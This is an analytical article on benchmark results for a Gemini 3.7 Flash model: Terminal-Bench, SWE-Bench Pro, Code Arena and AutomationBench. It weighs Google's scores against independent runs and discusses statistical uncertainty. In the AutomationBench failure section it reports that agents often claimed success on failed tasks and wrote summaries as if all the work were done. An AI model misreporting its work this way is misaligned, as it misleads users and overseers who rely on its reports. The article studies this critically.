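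Each Terminal-Bench task asks an agent to produce something in a sealed container, using a command line, where it types text commands. Test software then checks the result, and an attempt must pass every check to earn credit. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a results page from an independent testing company, includes a task in which the agent has to train a small text classifier on Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 MB, and the classifier must reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent never sees. An accurate classifier that is slightly too large earns nothing.

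Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas including software engineering, system administration, model training and security. The Terminal-Bench team released it in May to repair 28 tasks from version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine of them relied on outside software that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, the instructions for one task specified a different database language from the one its tests checked for. These repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1%.

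Version 3.0 followed in July with 74 harder tasks in seven domains. The tasks now extend to finance, engineering and science, and may require an agent to submit a mechanical design, a music score or a formal proof. Agents can use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the task. The Terminal-Bench team wanted the best models to solve at most 30% of the tasks, and the top score at release was 34.4%. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) describes the release as an alpha version and warns that tasks will keep changing.

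The August model card has scores on both versions:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | 14.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.0% | 5.4% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about seven more tasks than Gemini 3.6 Flash on each version of Terminal-Bench. The count rose from about 69 to 76 on version 2.1 (78.0% to 85.8%) and from about 4 to 11 on version 3.0. The second gain looks much more impressive because the score almost tripled. If each model had run once on its own random sample of tasks, the gain would be 1.4 standard errors on version 2.1 and 1.9 on version 3.0. Neither result would be convincing alone, but both show an improvement.

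3.7 Flash's 0.3-point lead over Sonnet 5 on version 3.0 is too small to show that it is the better model. Google's scores for Sonnet 5 and Terra match the ones the Terminal-Bench team published, which came from runs in Claude Code and Codex. The team's data for Terra cover 370 attempts, or five per task. If Sonnet 5 and 3.7 Flash also had five attempts per task, 3.7 Flash succeeded 55 times, one more than Sonnet 5.

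The lead also disappeared in the next version, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Terminal-Bench team removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours per task so that they would rarely run out of time. Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, reproduces Google's September scores of 23.6% for Terra, 12.4% for Sonnet 5 and 11.2% for 3.7 Flash. The best models have since scored much higher, with Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place at 67.2% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

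### Google's documents disagree

Google Cloud, the division that sells Gemini to businesses, publishes its own guides for developers. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* compares the model with 3.6 Flash on three of the same tests as the model card, and only one of the six scores is the same as in any of Google's other August documents. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, from September, has a third Terminal-Bench score for 3.7 Flash:

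| Test and model | Model card | 3.7 Flash guide | 3.8 Flash guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 3.6 Flash | 78.0% | 73.0% | |
| DeepSWE, 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 63.7% | |
| DeepSWE, 3.6 Flash | 48.6% | 49.0% | |
| Web development (Elo), 3.7 Flash | 1588 | 1592 | |
| Web development (Elo), 3.6 Flash | 1538 | 1532 | |

The card and the guide differ slightly on DeepSWE and web development. The DeepSWE gain is 16.7 points in the card and 14.7 in the guide, and the web development gain is 50 or 60 Elo points, depending on the document. Elo ratings change as new votes come in, so Google may have copied the web development ratings on different days.

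The Terminal-Bench gain is harder to dismiss. It is 7.8 points in the card and 12.1 in the first guide. Mixing documents could produce a gain as small as 3.6 points (the September guide's 81.6% minus the card's 78.0%) or as large as 12.8 (the card's 85.8% minus the first guide's 73.0%).

Each guide's score for the new model is close to the one in Google's launch material (85.1% against 85.8% for 3.7 Flash, and 90.8% against 89.4% for 3.8 Flash). But each guide's score for the older model is 4 or 5 points below its score in the August card, which makes the new release look better. In the September guide, 3.8 Flash gained 9.2 points over 3.7 Flash, compared with 3.6 points in the launch scores. Two cases are too few to establish that anyone chose the lower numbers on purpose, and Google may have rerun the older models under less favorable conditions.

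Of the scores in Google's September guide that can be checked against the August documents, only Terminal-Bench changed. On CharXiv (84.5%) and GDP.pdf (34.0%), 3.7 Flash has the same scores as in the model card, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it has the same score as in the earlier guide. Either Google didn't rerun every test for September, or most results came out the same.

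### What could explain it

None of the three documents gives a reason. Neither guide names a harness, a thinking level or a number of runs. The July card labels the 78.0% for 3.6 Flash as a Terminus 2 result, Terminus 2 being Terminal-Bench's standard harness. The August card repeats the score without the label, so it's unclear whether 3.7 Flash ran in the same harness. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which describes its tests of 3.5 Flash in May, names Terminus 2 for every model in the Terminal-Bench comparison.

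A change of harness could be enough to explain the gain in the model card. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Gemini CLI, Google's own command-line tool. That 8.1-point difference is slightly larger than the model card's gain. GPT-5.5 scored lower in Terminus 2 (78.2%) than in OpenAI's Codex (83.4%). The direction can change even with the same model and harnesses. When Vals AI ran GPT-5.5, it scored 19 points lower in Codex than in Terminus 2.

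The thinking level could also explain the difference. Both Gemini models default to medium, and a team that kept that setting would probably get lower scores than one that chose high.

A model can also lose points because Google's servers are busy, since an attempt on version 2.1 fails if the agent runs out of time. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger model than 3.7 Flash, scored 57.68%, about 20 points less than 3.7 Flash in the same harness. Something probably went wrong in that run, or Argon was too slow for the time limits.

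Google could also have changed the model between August and September. Both guides use the same identifier, `gemini-3.7-flash`, with no date or version number, so a developer couldn't have told whether the model had changed.

If every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, five full runs of 89 tasks can produce 85.8% (382 passes in 445 attempts) but not 85.1%, because 378 passes make 84.9% and 379 make 85.2%. The card's 78.0% for 3.6 Flash requires at least five runs. So Google must have tested 3.7 Flash more than once or counted the results in two ways, rather than just rounding the same runs differently in the card and the first guide.

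### Independent runs of both models

Outside testers avoid part of the problem, since they run both models themselves. Vals AI used Terminus 2 for all five models in Google's table:

| Model | Google's card | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 77.53% | −9.9 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8% | 77.53% | −8.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.4% | 74.53% | −5.9 points |
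| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.0% | 73.78% | −4.2 points |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 69.66% | −13.2 points |

The gain of 3.7 Flash over 3.6 Flash shrinks to 3.75 points. Vals AI (2026) ran 3.6 Flash through the whole test three times and reported a margin of ±1.63 points for its score. If 3.7 Flash also had three runs, it succeeded in 207 of 267 attempts, ten more than 3.6 Flash. If the margin is a standard error and about the same for both models, the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

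Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, found a gain of 8 points at high thinking, in line with the model card. This is compatible with Vals AI's smaller gain, because with margins of error this large, a true gain of 6 points could easily show up as 4 in one test and 8 in the other. The 12.1-point gain in Google Cloud's guide is harder to believe. Its 73.0% for 3.6 Flash is close to what Vals AI measured, but its 85.1% for 3.7 Flash is nearly 8 points above Vals AI's score.

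Google's table doesn't seem to understate its competitors' scores. Every competitor scores lower at Vals AI than in Google's card, and the Terminal-Bench team's own results for Terra (78.4%) and Sonnet 5 (74.6%) are also well below the scores Google lists for them. In May, Google took its competitors' Terminal-Bench scores from the test's public leaderboard, but the August card doesn't say where its competitor scores came from. 3.7 Flash trails Terra in the card but ties with it at Vals AI.

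Google reported that the earlier release, 3.6 Flash, beat 3.5 Flash by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Vals AI found it 0.4 points behind, which is essentially no difference. On the Vals Index, Vals AI's combined score across several kinds of work, 3.6 Flash scored 55.35% ±1.09, within 2.28 points of 3.5 Flash. The August release may therefore account for all of the progress on terminal work since May, though Vals AI measured a smaller gain than Google did.

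Terminal-Bench 2.1 no longer separates the best models well. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first at 91.4%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

### SWE-Bench Pro: 1.7 points

In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent gets a copy of a real software project and has to make a change that programmers once made to it. The test replaced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from Python projects on which the best models had become hard to tell apart. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored more than 70% on the older test and about 23% on the new one, whose makers took more care to keep the answers out of training data. Morph counts 731 tasks in the public set.

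In July, Google listed 3.6 Flash at 58.7%, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 63.2% and two other competitors. The test was missing from the August table, but Google Cloud's September guide lists 3.7 Flash at 60.4%, still below the July scores of all three competitors.

The 1.7-point gain combines scores from two documents. The same guide gives 3.7 Flash a Terminal-Bench score 4.2 points below the card's, so the true gain could be a few points higher. For 3.5 Flash, Google averaged five runs in an internal version of Antigravity, its coding tool. If it did the same for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, chance variation between runs would give the difference a standard error of at most 1.1 points. The result would then be compatible with any gain from zero to about 4 points, but not with one close to the 16 points on DeepSWE.

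The same thing happened with every recent Flash release:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 73.7% |

Over three releases, the Flash models gained 6.5 points on one test and 36.7 on the other. Why?

### A flawed test or a narrow improvement

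SWE-Bench Pro may not measure the improvement. Two companies with their own benchmarks to promote have criticized it. Datacurve caught agents searching for finished solutions, and Cognition reports that FrontierCode passes 81% fewer bad patches, which implies that SWE-Bench Pro passes a fair amount of work it should fail.

Grading errors do shrink differences between models. Suppose the tests wrongly reject a share *a* of good patches and wrongly accept a share *b* of bad ones. A model that truly solves a share *p* of the tasks then scores

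*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

and a true gain of *g* points appears as a gain of *g*(1 − *a* − *b*). With both error rates at 10%, a true gain of 16.3 points would still appear as 13. To reduce it to 1.7, the two rates would have to add up to about 90%, and a test that bad could barely tell a working patch from a broken one. So grading errors may well have hidden part of a gain, but they can't have hidden one as large as DeepSWE's.

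Copied or memorised solutions don't explain the small gain either. They could account for the older models' high scores, but 3.6 Flash still failed about 300 of the 731 tasks, and 3.7 Flash solved a net 12 more. Some of those 300 may be impossible because of faulty tests, but not all of them, since Grok 4.5 scored 64.7% in Google's July table.

Alternatively, 3.7 Flash may have improved at something that DeepSWE rewards and SWE-Bench Pro mostly doesn't, possibly meeting many conditions at once, regardless of how much code that takes. DeepSWE and FrontierCode both set a long list of conditions for each task, and an agent that forgets fewer requirements gains most on tasks that have many. Better performance on long tasks could also explain the DeepSWE gain, but it doesn't by itself explain the 9.2-point gain on FrontierCode, where the patches are smaller.

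The July table suggests that 3.7 Flash's gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small largely because of the test itself. In that table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna are 8.5 points apart on SWE-Bench Pro and 55 points apart on DeepSWE. Other companies' models also score closer together on SWE-Bench Pro, so a small gain there is weak evidence that 3.7 Flash barely improved. It is stronger evidence that the 16-point gain on DeepSWE won't carry over to every kind of programming. Someone who mostly wants the kinds of fixes found in SWE-Bench Pro may notice little difference between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash.

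Older programming tests can't resolve the question because the leading models already score near the maximum. Vals AI measured 3.6 Flash at 77.45% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, 1.96 points above 3.5 Flash. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* lists nine models between 93% and 97%, including GPT-5.6 Terra at 95.4%. The top scores are even closer together on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, last updated on 1 September, lists 3.8 Flash in third place with 89.48%, about one point behind the leader.

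## Code Arena: web pages judged by users

The programming tests above grade code using software or written criteria. In Code Arena, people compare two finished web pages or apps and pick the better one. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 50 rating points higher than 3.6 Flash. It also finished ahead of all three competitors in Google's table, which it did not do on DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench.

Google's model card calls the test "Code Arena", while its announcement uses the older name, "WebDev Arena". Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that runs the test, rebuilt WebDev Arena as Code Arena and started a new leaderboard with none of the old votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to 12 November 2025. The leaderboard is now titled "Code Arena | WebDev" (Arena, 2026). Since July, there has also been a separate Code Arena leaderboard for full-stack apps, which include the server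 and database behind a site. Google's ratings are for the front end, the part that runs in the browser.

### From a request to a rating

A user types a request, such as "Build a markdown editor with dark mode", and two models each build it. They work as agents in Arena's own environment, creating files, editing them and running commands. The user can try out both results, look at the source code and ask for changes before voting for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names stay hidden until the user votes, and votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings.

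Arena sorted more than 250,000 of these requests into seven overlapping categories. The largest, at about 29%, is for sites modelled on an existing product. One user asked for a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows, a start menu and a taskbar clock. About 15% of requests are for simulations, and the other categories include games, dashboards, shops and marketing sites. The share of games and simulations is shrinking, while practical requests such as dashboards and company websites are growing.

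Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method rates each AI model's strength with a single number, and the numbers are fitted together to match all the votes as closely as possible. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. Google labels the ratings Elo, after the similar system used in chess, and the win-rate formula given earlier works for both systems.

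### The ratings as win rates

Google DeepMind lists ratings for all five models:

| Model | Rating | Lead of 3.7 Flash | Expected win rate of 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1588 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1541 | 47 points | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1538 | 50 points | 57.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1535 | 53 points | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1523 | 65 points | 59.2% |

For Terra, the calculation is:

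10^(−65/400) = 10^(−0.1625) ≈ 0.688

1 / (1 + 0.688) ≈ 0.592

If 100 users each compared a page by 3.7 Flash with one by Terra and picked a winner, about 59 would pick 3.7 Flash's. Someone who upgraded from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash would still prefer the old model's page more than 40% of the time.

These win rates are predicted from each model's results against all the others, so they may differ from how often 3.7 Flash actually beat a particular rival. They are also averages over everything users ask for. In Arena's category rankings, an earlier Muse Spark did especially well on marketing sites and consumer apps, while GPT-5.5 was strongest on games and simulations. The lead of 3.7 Flash over Muse Spark 1.2 might therefore be smaller for a company website than for a chess game.

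Terra has the lowest rating of the five, although it beat 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE and in Google's Terminal-Bench scores. Code Arena's users apparently reward something those tests don't measure, probably good visual design.

Arena ran these models in the same environment, which avoids one problem with the FrontierCode comparison, where they ran in different companies' tools. (Arena does test some OpenAI models in Codex, but it labels those entries, and Terra's has no such label.) However, Arena lets developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, and a good one might improve the pages. Thinking levels also differ. Arena tested 3.7 Flash at high and Terra at "xhigh", but the changelog has no entry for 3.6 Flash, so its level is unclear. If Arena tested 3.6 Flash at the default, medium, some of the 50-point gain could come from 3.7 Flash's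 extra thinking.

### Votes and margins of error

Google gives no vote counts or margins. *Arena.ai* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, records figures from the 5 September leaderboard, though Tabbit could not recheck them later. 3.7 Flash had a rating of 1587 from 3,008 votes, with "±12" beside it. Tabbit calls the "±12" a rank spread, but it is almost certainly the rating's margin of error. On Arena's February leaderboard (2026), a model with a similar number of votes, 2,916, had a margin of 12 points.

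A rough calculation gives the same answer. After 3,008 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Each percentage point there equals about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is a little over 6 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points.

If 3.6 Flash's rating has the same margin of error, the margin for the difference between the two models is about 17 points. The true gain is then probably 33 to 67 points, or a win rate of 55% to 60%. 3.7 Flash also leads Sonnet 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Terra by well over 17 points, so its lead over Sonnet 5 is more convincing here than on FrontierCode, where it is 0.9 points. Sonnet 5, 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 are within 6 points of each other, so their order means little.

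The ratings barely changed after launch. Gemini 3.7 Flash was rated 1588 on 13 August and 1587 on 5 September. 0dev's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Rises to #12 on Frontend Code Arena Benchmark* gives 3.6 Flash 1537 points around its release, one point below the rating Google published three weeks later.

Rank is a worse guide to progress than rating. 3.6 Flash was 12th in July, while 3.7 Flash was 17th in September despite a rating 50 points higher, because stronger models had arrived in between. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 21st with 1567 points, 20 fewer than 3.7 Flash. That drop is slightly more than the margin of error and, like the drop on FrontierCode, calls for some caution about the 3.7 Flash score. The gain from 3.6 to 3.8 Flash is only 29 points, which gives 3.8 Flash an expected win rate of 54% against 3.6 Flash.

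### What a voter can see

Arena asks voters to consider whether an app works, is easy to use and matches the request. They also judge its looks. A person can easily tell whether a page looks dated or a menu feels awkward, but it would be hard to write a test for either. One request was for a chess game that highlights legal moves, detects checkmate and keeps a move history. A voter can find out in a few minutes whether the pieces move properly and the board is pleasant to use.

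Less common situations are harder to check. The chess game might mishandle castling or en passant, and a voter who plays ten moves may never notice. DeepSWE's hidden tests are meant to catch mistakes like these. Voters may also miss security problems, because a shop page can look finished even if its code would let an attacker run a script in another customer's browser.

Votes are also weak evidence of how easy the code is to maintain. Voters can see the source code, but few are likely to read hundreds of lines before choosing between two pages. If a model copied the same block of code into five places, the page would look the same as it would with clean code, but the next programmer would have to make every change to that block five times. FrontierCode penalises problems like this, so its 9.2-point gain is better evidence about code that a team has to maintain. Code Arena is more useful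 to someone who wants a prototype or a simple site that looks good straight away.

Anyone can vote, so the voters aren't a random sample of web developers or their customers. Arena discards votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns and votes where a model's identity leaked, but the remaining votes still reflect the tastes of people who chose to take part. A model's speed may also influence voters, because they can watch the apps appear as the models build them.

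### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, argued that Arena's rules favoured large developers. A company could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. That score would be partly luck, because if 50 equally good versions each get a slightly inaccurate rating, the highest will nearly always be too high. In the paper's simulation, this could raise a score by 100 points or more.

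Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of random variation. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. That is plausible, because with the standard error calculated above, the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. Arena also denied favouring large companies. In early 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a smaller developer, which was two to three times as many as for companies like OpenAI or xAI.

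Arena's 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let every developer test several versions under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If it collected votes before the model's release, it marks the rating "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This is stricter than Arena's 2025 plan, which was to use such a label only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. The 2026 rules don't require developers to disclose how many versions they tested.

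Google almost certainly tested 3.7 Flash on Arena before releasing it. The launch announcement included the 1588 rating, and Arena listed the model the same day, so the required votes must have come in earlier. On 5 September, the rating still had the "preliminary" label, which Arena uses for models with votes from before their release. Google had probably done the same in December 2025. TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* reported two Google models there under the names Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon, shortly before Gemini 3 Flash came out.

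Google hasn't said publicly how many versions of 3.7 Flash it tested. Even if it tested 50, luck would explain only 11 to 14 points of the 50-point gain, and less if Google also picked 3.6 Flash from several candidates. The rating's stability since launch is also mildly reassuring. If the launch rating came from about 1,000 votes, roughly two-thirds of the votes behind the September rating were new, and they gave nearly the same result.

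A bigger concern is that private tests help a company learn what Arena's voters like. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the developer, who can use them to improve the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a 112% improvement from training on Arena data. Arena replied that this result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 items that a language model grades, so it didn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the number, but there could still be a smaller effect. Arena argues that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best version is good. That seems right for the look of a web page, but it is less clear for code quality, which voters seldom check.

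Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with AI companies, because it sells evaluations to them. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. There is no sign that Arena favoured 3.7 Flash, and outsiders can partly check the rankings because Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data.

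### Newer models on the leaderboard

Google's table left out higher-rated models that were already available. On 19 June, Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard with 1654 points, 66 more than 3.7 Flash had at launch. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download for free, had 1593. Ratings from different months aren't perfectly comparable, but 3.7 Flash was probably about level with GLM-5.2, which had come out two months earlier.

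By 5 September, 16 models ranked above 3.7 Flash. Arena has since added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder Full and, on 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The changelog gives the date each model joined but not its rating, so it doesn't show which of them leads.

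## AutomationBench: business workflows across several applications

Of the five benchmarks in Google's announcement, Gemini 3.7 Flash made its largest relative gain on AutomationBench, which requires an agent to finish office work that involves several applications. The test comes from Zapier, whose software links web applications so that, for example, a new entry in one can trigger a message in another. According to Clifton's *Introducing AutomationBench* (2026), Zapier built the test for its own use, to choose which models to deploy, and released it publicly in April.

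### A small simulated company

Each task creates a simulated company with an inbox, spreadsheets, customer records and so on. The simulation covers 47 applications, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, and every model starts from the same data. The tasks come from sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Zapier has published 600 of them for research and keeps 657 others private for the official scores.

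The agent works through the applications' APIs (their interfaces for other programs) and never sees a screen. It has two tools. One searches the documentation of about 500 types of request and returns the five closest matches, and the other sends a request. The agent has up to 50 steps and can't ask questions.

When the agent stops, software checks the company's data and ignores the agent's own account of its work. The checks look for both changes that should have happened and changes that shouldn't have, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone in the company. A task counts only if every check passes. Zapier also records the share of checks passed, but only as a diagnostic.

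Zapier used language models to write the tasks in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), drawing on patterns from customers' workflows and complaints about Zapier's own agents. It then made the easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, near-identical names and rules that override other rules. The private tasks contain extra kinds of traps. To check that the tasks were solvable, Zapier gave models hints about which requests to send, and even small models then completed roughly 80% to 100% of them.

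### One task from start to finish

In one published sales task, a colleague tells the agent that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp. The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team, which involves five steps:

1. It picks the right deal. The customer database has similar deals for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation.
2. It converts the price of €120,000 to dollars. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, and the newer one, 1.30, gives $156,000.
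3. It looks up the customer's tier. An entry from December says Mid-Market, but a newer one from January says Enterprise.
4. It finds the routing policy, which is in an email. Under this policy, news of Enterprise deals goes to the executive team, and also to the support escalation team if the customer has a serious open support case.
5. It finds such a case. The case is filed under Meridian's parent company, so a search for Meridian Corp alone would miss it.

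The result depends on six checks: the right deal must be marked as won, each of the two teams must have an email with the correct details, and three other teams must not have received a notice. One of those three handles Mid-Market customers, so an agent that trusted the December entry would fail. The private tasks are usually longer, with about 18 checks each, based on the total of nearly 12,000 in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026).

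### The scores and who ran the test

Google DeepMind lists four models on the private set. The task counts below assume one run of all 657 tasks, and the standard errors assume a separate random draw of tasks for each model:

| Model | Score | Tasks completed | Gap to 3.7 Flash | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.4% | 200 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.6% | 155 | −6.8 points | 2.8 |
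| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.0% | 112 | −13.4 points | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 70 | −19.7 points | 9.1 |

The gain over 3.6 Flash is not plausibly due to chance. It is more certain than the larger gain on DeepSWE because AutomationBench has almost six times as many tasks. The lead over Terra is also fairly certain.

The "Private set" in the AutomationBench row of Google's table belongs to Zapier, which evaluates models on it when developers ask. Zapier probably ran all four models. Its leaderboard includes 3.7 Flash, and a later table from Google DeepMind labels the row "Zapier" and gives Claude Fable 5.1 the same 31.4% as Zapier's page. The August model card doesn't confirm that Zapier ran the models and gives no thinking levels for the test.

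Sonnet 5's score is surprisingly low for a model that nearly matched 3.7 Flash on FrontierCode. Safety filters may be part of the reason. When Zapier tested Fable 5.1, another Claude model had to take over on about 40% of the tasks because Fable's filter blocked a step. Zapier doesn't say in its notes whether Sonnet 5 had the same problem. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, was also well behind the leaders in April, at 5.3%.

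Gemini 3.7 Flash may have failed some tasks that 3.6 Flash completed, even though it completed 88 more overall. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal scores (9.9% and 9.6%), yet each failed about 70% of the tasks the other solved. The two Flash models are much more closely related and probably solve more of the same tasks, but a company with a working automation would still have reason to test it again before switching.

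### What still goes wrong

3.7 Flash failed about 457 of the 657 tasks, or 70%. Zapier's published analysis of failures covers older models, which often reported success on tasks they had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Opus 4.7 in 72%. These failures are harder to catch than ones that produce an error message, because a user who is told the work is finished has little reason to check it.

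Many agents gave up when a general search found nothing, or assumed data would be in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. An agent given 12 emails might process only some of them, then write a summary as if it had handled them all. Agents also reworded text they were told to include exactly.

The low scores come mostly from the traps and the layers of rules, and only partly from the large number of possible requests. When Zapier gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the tools each task needed, in a simpler format, its score rose from 9.6% to 14.3%. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

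### Why Artificial Analysis reports 62.7%

Artificial Analysis scored 3.7 Flash at 62.7% on AutomationBench-AA, its own version of the benchmark, ahead of Kimi K3 at 53% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.2%. That is more than twice the score in Google's table. Both versions use the same 657 private tasks and API tools, with a limit of 50 steps and a single run, but they score unfinished tasks differently.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which already hold at the start and which the agent must not break. A task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Otherwise, it earns the share of objectives completed. In the Meridian task, the deal and the two required emails would be objectives, and the three teams that shouldn't hear about it would be guardrails:

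| What the agent does | Zapier's score | AutomationBench-AA score |
|---|---|---|
| Gets everything right | 100% | 100% |
| Misses the support case and the second email | 0% | 67% |
| Uses the old exchange rate in both emails | 0% | 33% |
| Gets everything right but also notifies a wrong team | 0% | 0% |

Together, the two scores suggest that in nearly half of its failures, and possibly more, 3.7 Flash broke no guardrail but left something undone or got it wrong. No task can earn more than 100%, so a score of 62.7% means that the model broke no guardrail on at least 62.7% of the tasks. If it fully completed about 30.4%, as in Google's table, then it failed without breaking a guardrail on at least 32%. The calculation is approximate because the scores come from separate runs, perhaps at different thinking levels.

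Artificial Analysis didn't give a score for 3.6 Flash when it announced the 3.7 Flash result on AutomationBench-AA, so the announcement doesn't show whether the gain over 3.6 Flash repeats on this version. The closest comparison is with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 42.6% in July, 20.1 points below 3.7 Flash. In the launch figures that Kavukcuoglu posted, 3.5 Flash scored 13.4%, 17.0 points below 3.7 Flash. Most of the 20.1 points probably came with 3.7 Flash, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports no improvement from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash on its overall index. But an overall index can hide a change on one test, so this is only indirect support for the 13.4-point gain over 3.6 Flash.

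AutomationBench-AA is also an independent run of the same test, so it makes a mistake in the original scoring less likely but can't show whether the improvement carries over to other business software. Developers can train models on the 600 public tasks, which come from a similar distribution to the private ones. Zapier built the benchmark with Prime Intellect tools that use the same environment to test and train models, and Zapier suggests using the share of checks passed as a training signal. As with DeepSWE, training on similar tasks could raise the score even if the model hasn't memorised any answers. There is no direct evidence that Google trained 3.7 Flash this way. Such training would help explain why the model leads Sonnet 5 by 19.7 points here and by 0.9 on FrontierCode, though so would a real strength in office work.

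### How close it is to real business work

Google says the result shows that 3.7 Flash "can more effectively complete real-world business workflows". The claim of improvement is well supported, but "real-world" is more doubtful because every application in the test is simulated.

The simulation does capture much of what makes office work awkward. Its requests follow the format of the real applications' APIs, including required fields, long lists split over several pages and common error messages. Old entries are mixed with new ones, and the rule that settles a question may be in an email that the task doesn't mention. An agent that can't handle the Meridian task would probably struggle with a real company's records too.

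But the agent never has to log in. In a real company, its account might lack access to a finance spreadsheet, or have access to salary records that it shouldn't use. The simulated data also change only when the agent changes them, whereas a colleague might correct the deal's price while the agent is writing the email.

The model also can't ask anyone questions during a task, whereas an employee unsure which exchange rate applied could ask the finance team. Google says 3.7 Flash is better than 3.6 Flash at clarifying what a user wants when necessary. AutomationBench can't measure this, so the model may be more useful than its score suggests when someone is available to answer.

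The scoring also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. Under Zapier's rules, forgetting an internal notice is penalized as much as sending a customer's details to the wrong person. AutomationBench-AA penalizes forbidden actions more than omissions, but it penalizes all forbidden actions equally. For a business deciding whether to let an agent work unattended, the frequency of serious mistakes may matter more than the success rate. In July, 3.5 Flash broke the fewest guardrails per task of the models Artificial Analysis compared at launch, but it still averaged 0.46.

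The 30.4% score is not an estimate of the share of workflows the model could handle at a typical company. Zapier chose workflows that are difficult to set up, so the share could be much higher for routine work. The exact text checks can also reject acceptable results. In another published task, about a fire drill, a Slack message must contain "Due: 2026-02-18". A message with "due 18 February" would fail, though a colleague would understand it.

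Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test, so scores can rise faster than a model's usefulness at work. Both concerns apply to AutomationBench, which limits subjective judgement so that software can grade the results.

### Later scores on both versions

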